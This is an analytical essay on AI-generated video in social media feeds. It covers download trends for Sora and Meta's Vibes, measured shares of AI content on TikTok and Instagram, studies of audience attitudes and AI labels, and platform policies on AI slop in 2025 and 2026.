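Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, liked Vibes from the start. In *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he describes its imaginary landscapes and beautiful faces as "calming and inspiring". He also found it restful to know that everything was artificial, because on other feeds he had to keep working out which videos were real.

Thompson wasn't sure how many people would share his taste, but he thought Sora and Meta's Vibes suited different audiences. By an old rule of thumb, 90 per cent of an online service's users only consume, 9 per cent edit or pass things on, and 1 per cent create. Meta seemed to be serving the 90 per cent. When Sora did much better than Vibes in the download charts, Thompson decided he had underestimated how many people would enjoy making videos once it became easy.

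He may have changed his mind too soon. He was writing in the first weeks, when the charts measured how many people wanted to try Sora. By February, Sora's downloads had fallen sharply, while Meta was expanding Vibes. This doesn't prove he was right the first time, since Meta can use its advertising business to fund an experiment for longer than the experiment's popularity would justify.

Critics saw little to enjoy in either case. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, examines whether TikTok's model can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Social Media Today calls the clips soulless and argues that Meta should help people with ideas of their own instead of giving AI video a separate feed. These objections concern what a social network is for, so they and Thompson's account of his own enjoyment could both be right.

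### How much AI video reaches ordinary feeds

People made far more AI video elsewhere than on Sora. Coignion and colleagues add up figures from six other companies and get about 6.2 billion clips a year, including 3.8 billion made with Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's xAI. At the rate they measured, Sora's public clips would total about 22 million a year, a third of one per cent of that number.

The total comes to 17 million clips a day, half the number of videos people upload to TikTok. But it counts clips made, including failed attempts and private jokes, and doesn't measure how many were watched. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

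In June 2025, researchers at the research organisation AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. They checked the top 30 results by hand. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) report that about a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated images or video. Instagram's results included only 13 such posts.

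Over 80 per cent of the AI-made videos in TikTok's search results came from accounts that specialised in mass-producing AI content. This fits the economics of cheap clips described earlier. The researchers studied search results because a feed depends on each person's past behaviour. Their figure therefore covers a few popular subjects over a few days, not what the average user sees.

In a later test, Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened new accounts and classified 59 per cent of the videos in TikTok's main feed as AI slop, a much higher figure than in the earlier test. Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*, reports that this was roughly three times the rate on YouTube.

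The two TikTok figures, 25 per cent in 2025 and 59 per cent in 2026, don't measure growth. A fresh account keeps the tester's habits from affecting the result, but few people use TikTok without a viewing history, and the platform may show newcomers popular clips until it has data on their tastes. Counting more videos on the same new account wouldn't solve this problem. "Slop" is also a judgement of quality, so two people could watch the same feed and report different percentages.

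Platforms have no shared definition of "AI-generated". *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only nine platforms that explicitly define it. TikTok includes anything that AI has generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv includes only work for which AI did all or most of the production. A filmed recipe with an AI-altered background would count on TikTok but probably not on Pixiv.

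A newer technique makes AI-generated videos even harder to count. After Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, many creators began asking it to write programs that draw animated explainer videos frame by frame. These videos don't come from a video generator, so a count that looks for the typical flaws of generated footage could miss them. *After One-Click Video* (2026) reports that the team that wrote it used to spend five days on a five-minute science video and can now make three to five videos in a day. Platforms have not published figures for such videos.

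### What people say and what they watch

Much of the public comment on AI media is hostile. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) cites research in which 70 per cent of people felt that AI-generated content would harm their experience of social media. Yet *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of slop, opens with an AI-generated video that has had 186.5 million views. In the video, a poor ginger cat's partner leaves him for a rich white cat.

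Researchers analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments, written between January 2023 and October 2025, that contained the phrase "AI slop". People complained about distorted bodies, nonsensical plots and invented facts. Many were disturbed by how often the videos showed cruelty to animals. Others found slop entertaining, or defended good AI work against the label. People who enjoy such videos are less likely to call them slop, so this method is better for learning why people object than for measuring how common objections are.

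The hostile opinions of AI video and its huge audiences can both be real. Suppose everyone spends the same time watching videos, 70 per cent of people avoid AI clips entirely, and the other 30 per cent spend half their viewing time on them. AI clips then get 15 per cent of all viewing. A view can also come from someone who didn't realise the clip was AI-made, watched it in disbelief or regretted watching it. Automated accounts can add further views.

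Experiments with labels help separate dislike of the content from dislike of its origin. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers judged short fiction that carried an AI label, a human label or none. Their median guess at how long a story had taken to create was five minutes with an AI label and two hours with a human label.

Readers who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more. For one story, readers assumed less time had been spent under the AI label, which accounted for an estimated loss of about one point of enjoyment (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). The rest of the label's estimated effect was positive and slightly larger, so overall enjoyment was almost the same as under the human label. For another story, the estimated overall effect of the AI label was a loss of about 0.6 points.

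The label did not make every story less enjoyable, and its effect on whether readers would recommend a story depended on their attitude to AI (p = 0.006). The link between enjoyment and estimated writing time is also only a correlation, since people may guess that a story took longer to write because they enjoyed it. Short fiction requires more attention than a ten-second clip, so the results may not apply to video.

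*The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that tested AI-written titles, not AI-made videos. Access to the titles raised the number of videos people watched for a meaningful length of time by 1.6 per cent and total watch time by 0.9 per cent. The titles were often worse than those people wrote, but they helped because they gave the recommender more information to match videos to viewers.

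A rise in watch time does not necessarily mean that viewers approve of AI content. A better test would show people the same AI-made clips with and without labels, record how long they watched, and ask them the next day whether they were glad they had watched. None of these studies does all three.

### What the platforms did in 2026

Li and Banks note that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made managing AI slop a priority for 2026, although YouTube also offers Google's video generator to people who make Shorts. Meta's executives have defended a more neutral approach. Jagjit Chawla, a vice-president at Facebook, said its algorithm treats AI-made and human-made posts alike and responds to what each user engages with.

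Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, took a similar position in October 2026. *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We do not throttle the reach of AI content just for being AI content." He acknowledged that there was a lot of slop and that ranking sometimes made mistakes. He thought a ban impractical, but he wanted viewers to know when AI had generated something and wanted to stop people using AI to copy artists' work.

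There are good reasons for this policy. A rule against all AI video would remove Thompson's landscapes along with the fake doctors, and viewers disagree about which clips are slop. Ranking clips by each viewer's responses can give each viewer a different feed.

But the policy relies on engagement to show what each person likes. Someone who watches a distorted cat video twice to work out what is wrong with it sends the same signal as someone who loved it. Viewers can press "Not interested", but Li and Banks cite research suggesting that this often seems ineffective. Kapwing's test also points to a gap in the argument, at least for TikTok and YouTube. The user of a new account hasn't yet shown any liking for AI clips, so the platform must be relying on other people's behaviour or its own defaults.

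Clear labels would help both people who want to avoid AI video and those who, like Thompson, want to relax and enjoy it. In 2025 Stanusch and colleagues found that only about half of the AI-made results on TikTok had a label. On Instagram, three of 13 posts did (23 per cent), but that sample is too small for a reliable estimate. TikTok also let creators disclose AI use in a hashtag, which viewers might see only after opening the full description.

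Other platforms gave users more control. Pinterest added a setting that limits AI-made content, LinkedIn let people report AI slop in comments, and Instagram let them refuse AI remixes of their posts. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists these and other measures and concludes that platforms overestimated their audiences' enthusiasm for AI and that one of them will eventually ban it. That may be right, but complaints from artists, advertisers and the press could have led to the same measures even if most viewers were content.

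Few people turned on Meta's option to hide like counts, so optional settings will probably change few feeds. Snap's decision to stop recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight requires no action from viewers, but it makes such videos harder to find for people who enjoy them.
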